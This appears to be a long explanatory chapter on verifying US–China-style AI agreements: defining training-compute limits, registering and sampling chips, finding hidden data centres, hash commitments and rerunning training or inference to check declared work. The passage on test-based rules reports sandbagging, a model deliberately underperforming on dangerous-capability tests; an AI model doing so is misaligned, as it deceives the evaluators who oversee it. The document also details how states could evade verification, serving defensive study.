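Suppose two governments agree in principle not to race each other to build ever larger AI models. To turn this into a verifiable claim, their drafters have to specify the object, the property someone will measure, the threshold, the period, the evidence the Prover must provide, and what counts as a breach.

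A commitment could cover finished models, training runs or data centres. Training runs are a better choice than finished models, because a state can easily hide a copy of the weights. Harack and colleagues argue more generally for limiting the sources of power, such as coal and steel, rather than the tanks made from them, partly because nobody yet knows how powerful AI will become. The definition of a training run also has to prevent a state from splitting one large run into two permitted ones by stopping halfway and calling the rest a new model. It can do this by counting all the computation behind a model's weights. Harack and colleagues suggest that any model declared as new should start from random numbers whose source the Verifier can check, which would expose a continued run.

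Both sides should measure the property in the same way, which they would for total FLOP but not for a term like "advanced". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers any rule that drafters can express as measurable properties of the models, data and code in large-scale AI work. For instance, a promise to halt work on a dangerous model becomes a claim that no better-performing model descends from it and that it produces no new outputs at scale. The study is a working paper that drew on 18 expert interviews and had not been formally peer reviewed.

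The choice of property also affects how much a state must reveal. A limit on how many chips an operator may link together requires little disclosure about the operator's work, but Harack and colleagues expect that it would only make very large models slower and more expensive to train, and that it would hamper legitimate work too. A limit on FLOP is more precise but requires more disclosure.

The threshold and the period between declarations depend on each other. For example, an agreement might forbid training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and one state might have declared 100,000 AI chips, each of which delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in practice. Together the chips deliver 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second, so if all of them trained one model, they would reach the limit in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The state could therefore complete a dozen such runs between annual declarations, but at most about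 a quarter of one between weekly declarations.

Drafters also have to say what evidence the Prover must hand over. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) notes that rules in the European Union, the United States and China already require developers to report on their own systems, but warns that these reports do not replace outside oversight. Admitting inspectors is not enough either, because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, a person standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. The agreement should therefore list what the Verifier receives, such as the number and location of chips, a record of each large job, and the right to pick jobs and rerun parts of them.

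A breach clause that covers only oversized training runs would leave a loophole, because a state that destroyed its records could say nobody had proved a violation. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a breach.

The vague promise about racing might then become: "From 1 January, we will train no model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP in total. Each week we will report every large job on our chips. Losing a record or refusing a requested sample is a breach."

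### The pledge on humans in military decisions

After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent described a pledge to keep humans involved in military AI decisions and major operations. Parts of it would be easy to make more precise. Negotiators could define a major operation by the number of missiles fired or troops sent across a border. They would argue about the number, as their predecessors argued about whether to allow three inspections or seven, but a Verifier could check compliance with either side's figure.

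The object of the commitment is less clear, because AI might choose the targets, plan the route, recommend the timing or fire the weapon. A person could take part in one of these steps and leave the rest to AI, so the drafters would have to name a particular decision, such as the order to release a weapon.

Human involvement is even harder to measure. Suppose a system proposes 300 targets in an hour and one officer approves them all, spending 12 seconds on each. A log would show that she approved every strike, but not whether she understood any of them. The agreement could require a minimum time for each decision or a second officer's approval, but two officers could meet both requirements by waiting out the minimum time and approving each target without examining it.

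Inspecting the weapon instead raises other difficulties. Harack and colleagues consider having a neutral inspector confirm that a weapon's onboard AI cannot fire it. An automated system elsewhere could still send the firing signal by radio. The restriction would still have some effect, because the weapon would depend on a link to its base that an enemy could jam. But the owner could also install different software after the inspector left, and almost any detail of the design might help an adversary defeat the weapon.

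The weapon could also keep a log, which the state would submit for neutral analysis later, perhaps years after a war. A cryptographic commitment, a short code sent at the time, would expose later changes to the log. Harack and colleagues think that this requires no speculative technology, but that other states might not trust such a late check. Human evaluators would also learn about the state's operations and equipment. A computer might be able to do the analysis privately instead, but programming it to judge whether an attack followed the rules would be extremely difficult.

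A narrower pledge would help a little. The two governments could promise, for example, that every order to launch a nuclear missile will carry codes from two named officers. Each would then know exactly what the other had promised, but neither could check it unless the other opened some of its most secret records.

### Which agreements states could verify

Harack and colleagues rated several families of agreements by whether states could verify them today and whether they could do so after five years of serious effort.

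| Family | Example | Today | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Working towards a common international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to dangerous computations | No | Maybe |
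| Regulate data centres | Rules on the computations they run | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Transfers are politically limited because a state that gives away chips or know-how has to accept some risk that the recipient will misuse them. Pooling is easier to verify because members of a joint institution can normally see what happens to their contributions.

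The ratings are the researchers' judgments. To avoid optimism, they assumed that developers could train large models across many small sites, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that treaties might have to cover secret military uses of AI. They still estimate that a crash programme could make a few key data centres verifiable in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense work. Both estimates depend on governments wanting verification.

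Rules for data centres are rated "no" in the column for today, slightly below rules for weapons. Weapons rules rate worst over the longer term because five years of effort would make them only a little easier to check. Engineers can inspect a data centre, fit it with monitoring devices and guard it afterwards, but a weapon moves around, may be out of contact for long periods and has little computing power to spare for checks. A chip could in principle shut down whenever its software broke a rule, but an army is unlikely to accept a weapon that might switch itself off in battle.

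### Three claims about data centres

Amodo gives examples of useful claims, such as that certain chips are doing only inference or that the model running on them has passed particular tests. Both are easier to check than the military pledge, and so is a claim that a state has made no undeclared training run above a set size. The table gives an illustrative draft of each.

| | These chips only run inference | The model served is the one that was tested | No undeclared training run exceeds the limit |
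|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Listed chips at a declared site | The model answering requests on listed chips | All AI training under the state's control |
| Property | Whether a job changes a model's weights | Whether the weights and settings match the tested version | Total FLOP behind each undeclared model |
| Threshold | No training jobs | Exact match | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Period | Continuous, with weekly reports | Every request after the test | Continuous, with weekly reports |
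| Evidence owed | Records of all jobs, and samples to rerun | A record of the model used, and random requests to rerun | Lists of chips and sites, records of large jobs, and access to suspected sites |
| Breach | A training job or a missing record | A mismatch or a missing record | An undeclared run above the limit, a missing record or a refused inspection |

A site could truthfully claim to run only inference and still contribute to training, a gap that drafters could easily miss. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model attempts a task many times, and the developer then adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that succeeded. Making the attempts is inference, so one site could make them and send the results to another site for training. An agreement meant to prevent training would have to restrict where such outputs go, or count the computation used to produce them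 towards the training limit.

To support the claim about the tested model, the operator can compute a short fingerprint of the weights file that would change if anyone altered a single number. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, that well-designed systems can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. The operator can then use cryptography to prove such facts to outsiders without revealing the weights.

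Matching weights are not enough, because a model can behave differently if its operator changes its standing instructions, removes a filter or connects it to new tools. The tested version should therefore include these settings. Developers update their models often, so requiring an exact match would force them to repeat the tests after every update. An exception for small changes would require a definition of "small".

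Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, examine how governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims" in a joint paper that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026. The paper describes three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. For the claim about the tested model, auditors could examine the operator's records (oversight), a cryptographic proof could show that the tested model produced a given answer (proof), and a device in the data centre could record which model the chips load (infrastructure).

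Shih and colleagues caution that some of these mechanisms are more mature than others and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and talks with public authorities and industry. Their paper does not commit either government, but officials in both countries can use it as a shared vocabulary to discuss what to check.

### Four things a Verifier has to establish

Baker and colleagues adapted a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency to work out what a Verifier would need to know before concluding that all of a state's large-scale AI work complies with a rule. By large-scale they mean work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. The state first declares which large groups of chips it has and what it used them for. The Verifier then has four subgoals:

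- Confirm that the Prover produced its declared models and outputs in the way it claims.
- Confirm that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rule requires. An honest declaration can still reveal a breach, for example if the training data includes forbidden biological sequences.
- Confirm that the declarations account for all large-scale use of the known data centres.
- Confirm that the state has no hidden data centres, or scattered collections of chips that add up to one.

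If all four claims hold, no large violation is possible, since every large job must run on either known or hidden chips. In practice the Verifier will be more confident about some claims than others, and a cheating state will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. Suppose the Verifier has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a false job record, 80 per cent for a forbidden property, 85 per cent for an unreported job at a known site, and 30 per cent for a hidden site. The state will build a hidden site, so the Verifier has only about a 30 per cent chance of catching it, and spending more on checking job records would not improve that chance.

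A state might also split a violation between two routes. In the illustrative case, it could do 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training at a hidden site and another 6 × 10²⁵ in unreported jobs at a known one. The total would exceed the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but checks designed to detect only violations of that size would miss both halves. Baker and colleagues suggest using a lower threshold for each check, such as half the overall limit. Each half of this violation would exceed that threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

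Narrower claims take less work to verify. To confirm that certain chips are serving a tested model, a Verifier must examine those chips and that model, but need not search the country for hidden buildings. Small violations are hard to detect whatever the claim. Baker and colleagues consider it feasible to verify a rule covering 90 per cent of a large model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it, because a short training job could add the remaining, forbidden data.

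### Why it is harder to show that something did not happen

A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it. Harack and colleagues observe that the established way to prove possession of a nuclear weapon is to detonate one. A state has no comparable way to show that it lacks a capability. Even if it opens one laboratory's records and explains everything the staff did, another laboratory could be doing forbidden work.

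Verifiers partly avoid this problem by starting from declarations, which make specific statements about known places and machines, and then looking for omissions. Limits on physical resources also help, because confirming how much computing went to permitted work shows how much could have gone to anything else. In the illustrative case, 100,000 chips can deliver at most 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days. If the Verifier has confirmed permitted work that used 95 per cent of this, only about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP remained for other work. At that rate, a secret run would take about 19 months to reach the limit.

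The agreement would have to carry each month's unexplained remainder forward, or a patient state could use a little spare capacity every month without raising an alarm. The calculation also covers only the chips the Verifier knows about, so secret chip production could make it misleading. Harack and colleagues point out, though, that a country can't use the money and skilled people it puts into known production for secret production.

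### When a state obeys the rule but defeats its purpose

Governments may fear a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon, but they limit training FLOP because they can measure it. A checking system could therefore work perfectly and still fail to protect anyone. Baker and colleagues accept that even a robustly verified limit on training, or on a test score, leaves open whether the rule addresses the original concern.

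The 1972 freeze on missile launchers had the same flaw, which the SALT II counting rule was meant to fix. A limit on FLOP may need revising more often because better methods keep weakening it.

States could lower the limit as algorithms improve. Baker and colleagues recommend setting conservative thresholds where precise ones are impossible and reassessing them periodically. Harack and colleagues also want provisions for rapid revision, and note that the right limit could rise if dangerous capabilities need larger models than expected.

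But lowering the limit makes verification harder. If the computation needed halves every year, as in the earlier example, the limit must fall to 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three years. The 100,000 chips could then reach it in 3.6 days instead of 29, and weekly reports would be too slow. A hidden site with only 12,500 chips could reach the new limit in 29 days. The Verifier would have to check more often and look for smaller buildings.

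Another response is to restrict the research that produces better algorithms. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit both the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. Restricting research addresses the cause of the problem, but research is much harder to observe than a data centre. Harack and colleagues think that governing algorithms would require controls on the people who develop them, and that the algorithms may be extremely sensitive. Baker and colleagues mention a costly option, which is to limit experiments that use large amounts of computation. These limits would be easier to check because such experiments need many chips.

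Baker and colleagues also doubt that any agreement could hold back a particular capability indefinitely. They would instead use verification to watch the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the capability spreads. A limit that becomes obsolete in five years could still be worthwhile if governments used that time well, but this does not answer the objection for anyone who wants a permanent ban.

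Rules based on test results have a different weakness. A developer can train a model to do well on a known test without making it safe, and a model may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging as an open problem in evaluation. They recommend that states keep parts of their tests secret, and that Verifiers combine test results with a review of the training plan and proof that the developer followed it. If a model does poorly on a biology test but its training records show a large collection of virology papers, the Verifier has a reason to investigate. A capable model might work out something dangerous from ordinary science, so banning such papers would not solve the problem.

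Providing for revisions in the agreement can make it more likely that an outdated limit will be changed, but a state that benefits from the limit may still refuse. Negotiators could instead have the limit fall by a fixed percentage each year unless both states agree to stop the reductions. A state that wanted to keep the old limit would then need the other's consent.

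## Counting the chips and looking for undeclared ones

A Verifier must know how many AI chips the other state has before it can apply a limit on training, whether that limit stays fixed or falls each year. A state can cheat by listing chips that are no longer where it says they are, or by leaving chips off the list. Inspectors can easily detect when listed chips are missing by checking a random sample of the list. Unlisted chips are much harder to find because no sample of the list will include them.

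### The first declaration

Counting starts with each state declaring its sites and chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan for this, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with a commentary. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to list every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring those chips into declared sites. The draft measures computing power in units of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip, so a state could not shrink its total by owning fewer, faster chips. The list would give each chip's type, location and serial number, and the state would update it at least every 90 days.

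Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would have to register. A training run on sixteen H100s would take two years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft has to cover such small groups of chips because its limit is a hundred times lower than the 10²⁶ FLOP in the earlier examples.

A state can declare its chips without granting any access, but the declaration alone shows only what the state is willing to admit. Governments may worry that declarations would give an enemy a list of targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk.

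A state could also truck chips away before anyone arrives to count them. Scher and colleagues therefore propose sending inspectors to the major data centres on the first day and watching the surroundings from the air. Their timetable covers sites with more than 10,000 H100s immediately, those with more than 1,000 by the tenth day, those with more than 100 by the hundredth, and the rest within two years. Relatively few buildings hold most of the world's AI chips, so the first stages would cover the majority of the chips. Scher and colleagues call the numbers in the draft their best guesses.

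### Checking the list against sales

To find omissions, the Verifier needs a second list that the Prover did not write. Scher and colleagues would get one from the sales records of server builders and of chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. Few companies are involved. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and two or three firms dominate the high-speed memory that AI chips require.

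Suppose the records show that buyers in one state have bought 120,000 chips. The state declares 100,000 and has papers showing that it scrapped 6,000 and sold 4,000 abroad. That leaves 10,000 unexplained. They are only about 8 per cent of the total, but they would be enough for a forbidden training run. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they cannot account for some of a state's plutonium.

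Sales records become less reliable each time a chip changes hands, and buyers can use shell companies to hide their identities. Nvidia's records of American purchases may also satisfy Washington but not Beijing, because Nvidia is an American company. Memory makers' shipment records could provide a cross-check. If each chip of a certain type needs five memory stacks and the makers have shipped a million stacks for it, at most 200,000 such chips can exist, whatever their designer reports.

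### Counting a random sample

Inspectors can check a random sample of the chips on the list instead of examining every one. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing and inspectors check *n* at random, their chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 1 per cent missing and 300 checks, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

The number of checks inspectors need depends on the share of chips that is missing and hardly on the length of the list. If a state has declared 100,000 chips and moved 8,000 elsewhere, 36 checks give a 95 per cent chance of noticing that chips are missing. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. In a list of 4 million, the same 8,000 would be only 0.2 per cent, and inspectors would need about 1,500 checks, which is still manageable.

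If inspectors find all 300 chips in the sample, they can be fairly confident that less than 1 per cent of the listed chips are missing, though in a list of 100,000 that could still be several hundred. The calculation assumes that the Verifier chooses the sample and that the Prover cannot move chips to where inspectors will look. Otherwise a state could show inspectors the same chips in one city on Monday and in another on Thursday. Visiting several sites on the same day would prevent this.

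Chips often sit eight to a server, and a cheating state would probably remove whole servers. Checking all eight chips in a server therefore gives inspectors little more information than checking one. Some chips will also be missing for innocent reasons. If 1 per cent are away for repair, a sample of 300 will include about three empty places, compared with about 24 if a state has moved 8 per cent. The register has to record repairs promptly so that inspectors can distinguish them from cheating.

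Inspectors should also sample racks in the building and look up their chips in the register. Baker and colleagues warn that an undeclared group of chips could be part of a known data centre. A state that kept 8,000 extra chips behind a locked door could pass every check that started from the register.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a low-technology approach based on such visits. States report their sites, count the chips and keep a registry, and inspectors confirm that a random sample of the chips is present. According to MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of the report, inspections could begin almost immediately with current technology. They would require a country to give inspectors physical access to some of its most valuable buildings.

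AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* makes a stronger claim for simple methods, comparing an unapproved training run to a plane trying to leave a runway without an air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison works for a data centre where inspectors are present, but not for a state's secret site that inspectors don't know about.

### Seals, cameras, transfers and scrap

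A count is accurate only on the day inspectors make it. Between visits they could rely on seals and cameras, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. Scher and Thiergart would add cameras and perimeter controls where occasional visits are too slow to catch chips being moved. Seals suit a store of nuclear material better than a working data centre, where technicians regularly have a legitimate reason to break them to replace faulty parts. Inspectors therefore have to compare the broken seals with the repair log and the camera recordings. Cameras can fail or miss a corner, and the host will want to control what else they show.

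The MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice before a state moves AI chips at home or abroad. The treaty's technical body must approve the move, and its inspectors may watch. For an international transfer, the sending and receiving states must agree on the route with that body and confirm receipt to it. This would leave a gap in tracking only if the two states colluded or a shipment disappeared on the way.

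A state could hide chips by reporting, say, 8,000 old ones as broken, taking them off the register and installing them somewhere else. Under the draft, a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, and nobody may salvage its parts without permission.

### How big a hidden site would have to be

In the running example, each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in practice, about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed. Eight thousand such chips deliver 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second and would take about 31 million seconds, or just under a year, to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. At $30,000 each, they would cost $240 million, a small sum for a great power.

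An H100 draws 700 watts, so the chips alone would need 5.6 megawatts. If the rest of the servers and the cooling doubled that, the site would draw about 11 megawatts, roughly as much as 9,000 American homes. Plenty of ordinary factories draw that much. A state that wanted to finish in 29 days would need 100,000 chips and 140 megawatts, and would be much easier to spot.

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about sites with 1,000. The hypothetical site is slightly below the 10,000 mark. A year earlier, Scher and Thiergart were more pessimistic. They thought searching for data centres might work if only sites above 50,000 chips mattered, but expected smaller ones to be too easy to hide for a treaty to depend on finding them. Nobody has tested either judgment against a state trying to hide its data centres.

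The estimate of 8,000 chips may also be too high. Scher and colleagues assume that chips can run at half their rated speed and use a less precise number format that doubles that speed. On those assumptions, which they call realistic but optimistic, about 3,200 chips could finish the run in a year using 4.5 megawatts of power.

A cheating state that works slowly has to keep its site hidden for longer, which gives the Verifier more time to find it. If the Verifier had a 5 per cent chance of discovering the site in any month, the chance over a year would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. A run on 100,000 chips would be over in one month, but the chance of discovery in that month would be far higher.

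### Searching for undeclared sites

Analysts can look for data centres in satellite images without anyone's permission. Large ones have electrical substations and rows of cooling equipment, and they give off heat that infrared cameras can detect. According to Wasil and colleagues, a state could hide a data centre by building it underground or by pumping its heat into a large body of water. Analysts also have trouble telling AI data centres from others. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of tens of thousands of data centres worldwide, of which only a small fraction are likely to contain AI chips.

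Electricity use can also reveal undeclared chips. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city and needs transmission lines that are visible from space. Scher and colleagues would also check other heavy users of electricity, perhaps by sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to confirm that it had not become a data centre. An 11-megawatt site would not stand out. To find one, the Verifier would need detailed records from the electricity grid, which it would have to request from the host or steal, and a state could avoid the grid by putting its chips inside a power station.

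Each inspection is more useful when there are fewer suspected sites, as with the ambiguous tremors of the 1960s. Twenty random visits among 2,000 buildings that draw about the right amount of power would have a 1 per cent chance of finding the secret site. If customs records, purchases of cooling equipment and financial data cut the list to 50 buildings, the chance would rise to 40 per cent. Other countries can supply these records, but shell companies can disguise the buyer, and chips that a country makes for itself never pass through customs.

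Intelligence agencies can add intercepted messages and reports from insiders. They may be unable to share this evidence without exposing its source, and the accused state can say it was fabricated. The evidence is most useful for choosing which building inspectors should enter. They can then tell from the racks and cooling equipment whether it is a data center, provided the host lets them in before it can empty the building.

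Wasil and colleagues list ten verification methods, grouped by the cooperation each requires. The table compares them with Scher and Thiergart's low-technology route and the MIRI draft.

| Method | Access needed | How a state could evade it | Low-technology route | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | None | Underground sites, hidden cooling | Possible as part of intelligence work | Yes, mainly for large sites |
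| Whistleblowers | Willing insiders | Secrecy, very small teams | Useful support | Yes |
| Energy monitoring | Grid data or meters | Masked use, a site in a power station | Optional search method | Yes, for the largest sites |
| Customs data | Trade records | Local production, older chips | Part of supply-chain tracking | Yes, with approval for each transfer |
| Financial intelligence | Bank and sales records | Shell companies | Not a main element | Yes |
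| Data-centre inspections | Entry to sites | Hidden hardware, false logs | Central | Central |
| Chip-factory inspections | Entry to factories | A hidden factory | Central for new chips | Central for new chips |
| AI-developer inspections | Staff, documents and perhaps code | Hidden code, work at an unregistered organisation | Not needed for a count | Yes, for larger training runs |
| Chip location tracking | Special features on or beside chips | Altered hardware, false locations | No, a separate high-technology route | A supplement |
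| Chip-based reporting | Rules for chip design | Altered software, scattered training | No | A later goal |

Wasil and colleagues expect each method to cover gaps in the others, but do not estimate how likely any of them is to work. Combining methods helps most when evading one does not help a state evade another. For example, an underground site is hidden from satellites but still needs chips, which a manufacturer may have sold and recorded. That is the main argument for Scher and Thiergart's advice to track chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for buildings. They count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced AI chips. The MIRI draft also tracks chips from the factory, but adds a search for buildings to account for chips that left the factory years ago.

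### Smuggled chips and chips made in China

Scher and colleagues write that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China despite American export controls. They give no source for this range, and its width shows how poor the information is. To leave fewer than the 8,000 chips in the example undeclared, China would have to declare more than 92 per cent of its smuggled H100s even at the low end of the range, and more than 99 per cent at the high end.

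Smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden from the Chinese government, and many of their owners may have just wanted to run a business. Without an amnesty, owners who declared their chips would incriminate themselves, so many would keep quiet. An amnesty could bring the chips onto the register, but the United States would have to accept the declaration without punishing the buyers. The draft would also let governments buy the chips, or let owners move them to a monitored site and keep using them remotely.

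Chips made in China create a different gap, because no foreign manufacturer has a list of their sales. Scher and colleagues describe an emerging domestic supply chain that already makes some notable AI chips. An American Verifier would need inspectors at the factories. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area or the number of its lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, but this would be too rough for a register. If a factory makes 30,000 chips a month and inspectors can estimate its output only to within 10 per cent, it could divert 3,000 a month without the estimate revealing it, and reach the 8,000 in under three months. Inspectors would have to record every chip as it left, as American inspectors did with missiles at Votkinsk.

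The draft would stop production at any AI chip factory that inspectors could not monitor, and would allow a cap on annual output. A state might still build a secret factory, but Scher and Thiergart think tracking essential equipment, such as the most advanced lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, could probably prevent this for years. With new production under control, a hidden stock could not grow, and Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years. Confidence in the count should therefore improve with time.

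### Chips that report their own location

A chip can help prove its location by answering messages from servers at known positions. No signal travels faster than light, so if a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. The chip signs each reply with a secret digital key to show that another machine is not answering in its place.

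The check depends on keeping that key secret. Anyone who extracted it could use an ordinary computer in the declared city to answer for a chip that was somewhere else. H100s have such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that its protection would withstand attacks by the most capable states, and MIRI was still calling for better tamper-proofing in 2026. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a separate secure device fitted beside existing chips might take one or two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. Owners could also refuse a software update that added tracking to their existing chips.

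Even a secure version would do more against smuggling than against a cheating government. It could show that a chip sold to a company in Malaysia had turned up in China. But if China moved 8,000 of its own chips from a declared building to a secret one 20 kilometres away, the extra travel time would be about a tenth of a millisecond, which ordinary network delays could easily hide. Inspectors would still have to visit the declared building and count the chips.

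### Training spread over many sites

A state could spread its hidden chips across several sites. Scher and Thiergart report that Google trained its early Gemini models across several data centres, and smaller research projects have reduced the data that distant chips must exchange during training. Scher and Thiergart expect such methods to work at large scale, and point out that a government breaking a treaty would tolerate slower and more expensive training than a company would.

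Eight sites with 1,000 chips each would draw about 1.4 megawatts apiece. Scher and colleagues become unsure at that size whether anyone could find the sites. Their draft would also leave 500 separate sets of 16 chips, or 8,000 chips in total, outside the register. It forbids owners to link such sets or use them for banned training, but a Verifier would have to detect violations.

Splitting the work also gives the Verifier more sites to find. In the earlier example, a single site had a 46 per cent chance of being found over a year. Eight sites would be safer for the cheating state only if each had less than about a 7 per cent chance of being found, assuming the discoveries were independent and finding one site exposed the whole project. The state would also need more staff, more leases and fast connections between the buildings.

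A forbidden training run becomes easier to hide if the limit has to fall as training methods improve, because the run then needs fewer chips. With the yearly halving assumed earlier, about 1,000 chips could complete a forbidden year-long run after three years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation required has been falling by a factor of three each year, and at that rate about 300 chips would be enough. Most of a hidden stock of 8,000 chips could therefore fail with age, and the rest could still be enough to break the agreement.

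## Checking what the declared chips computed

Once inspectors have found all 100,000 declared chips, the Verifier still has to establish what those chips computed. It has the state's own list of jobs, but the list may omit jobs or describe them falsely.

Most recent proposals test the list with some version of the same procedure:

1. While a job runs, the state saves its code, data and intermediate results, and sends the Verifier short codes that fix what it has saved.
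2. Later the Verifier picks segments of the job at random.
3. The state loads the saved data for those segments into machines that both sides trust, and the machines repeat the calculation.
4. The machines compare the new results with the saved ones and report whether they agree.
5. The Verifier adds up the confirmed work and compares the total with what the chips could have done in that time.

Rival states would probably have to build and guard the trusted machines together, since each would suspect the other's equipment.

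### Committing to the record

The short codes in the first step are hashes. A hash function turns data of any size into a string of fixed length. The same data always gives the same string, and nobody can work back from the string to the data. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3, so anyone who holds the first string can detect a change to a single letter.

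A state can use a hash to make a cryptographic commitment to its training log without revealing the contents. On Monday it adds a long random number to the log, hashes the two together, and sends the hash to the Verifier. Without the random number, the Verifier could guess the contents of a short, predictable log by hashing likely versions of it. On Friday the Verifier asks to check the log, and the trusted machines hash the log and number again. If the state has altered one line since Monday, the two hashes will differ.

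An ordinary checksum is too weak for this. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* gives the example of a forger who raises the amount on a payment order from 1,000 to 9,000, then adjusts a few characters of padding until the checksum matches the original. With a good cryptographic hash, finding such padding would take an impossible amount of computation.

A state can also commit to a million records with one string, by hashing the records, then hashing the hashes in pairs until one is left. To show later that a particular record was among the million, it has to reveal that record and about 20 hashes, and can keep the other records private.

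A commitment only stops a state from changing its log after it learns which part the Verifier wants to see. It doesn't show that the log is accurate, because a state can commit to a false log just as easily.

### Repeating short stretches of training

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early version of this procedure. In his design, each chip's firmware, its built-in control software, occasionally saves a copy of the model weights in the chip's memory. The developer keeps a training transcript containing the data, settings and intermediate weights. For each saved copy that inspectors find, the developer must produce the matching transcript, and the two sides check that training from it would have led to those weights. A large run leaves copies on thousands of chips, so inspectors need to examine only a random sample of the chips.

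Shavit built on proof-of-learning, a technique that other researchers published in 2021. Someone who claims to have trained a model hands over intermediate versions of it, and the checker picks two consecutive versions and repeats the training between them. One intended use was to settle disputes over a model's ownership, in which the claimant wants to show that they did the work. A state under a training limit may want to hide some of the work it did. Shavit therefore needed a stronger version that would also rule out a false transcript that led to the same weights, and he presented this as an open problem.

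The time needed for checking depends heavily on the length of the segments. Suppose a run used 100,000 chips for 100 days and the state saved its progress every hour, giving 2,400 segments. If the state invented a tenth of them, 30 random picks would have a 96 per cent chance of including a false one, by the same formula as for missing chips. But a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips would need 100 hours to repeat one segment, and about four months to repeat all 30. With ten-second segments, it could repeat all 30 in a little over eight hours, but the state would have to save its progress every ten seconds, which for a large model can mean storing terabytes each time.

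A successful rerun shows that the declared code and data produced the declared result. It does not show that the code did nothing else, because a program could do permitted and forbidden work at once. Baker and colleagues list tests for code and data designed to fool partial reruns among the unsolved research problems.

### When honest reruns disagree

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. On a machine that keeps three significant figures, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 gives 101. AI chips add billions of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and what else is running, so an honest rerun rarely matches the original to the last digit. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which a large language model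 received the same prompt 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness switched off, and gave 80 different answers.

Small numerical differences between a rerun and the original are awkward for a system based on hashes, because two sets of numbers that differ only in the last digit have completely different hashes. The Verifier therefore has to check that the saved data matches the hash exactly, and separately that the rerun matches the saved data within some tolerance. A state could hide small deviations inside that tolerance, so the Verifier wants it to be narrow.

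DiFR, short for divergence from reference, narrows the tolerance for inference. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. It scores each possible token, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A single starting number, the seed, determines all the random numbers, so a Verifier who knows the seed can reproduce them.

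The Verifier's machine computes a total for each possible token, ℓ + *T* × *g*, where ℓ is the token's score, *g* is its random number and *T* is a setting for the amount of randomness. The gap is the total for the Verifier's token minus the total for the token the state recorded. Suppose the totals are 5.2 for "stream", which is the Verifier's token, 5.1 for "river" and 2.1 for "bank". If the state recorded "river", the gap is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it recorded "bank", the gap is 3.1, which rounding almost certainly could not explain. The Verifier averages the gaps over many tokens.

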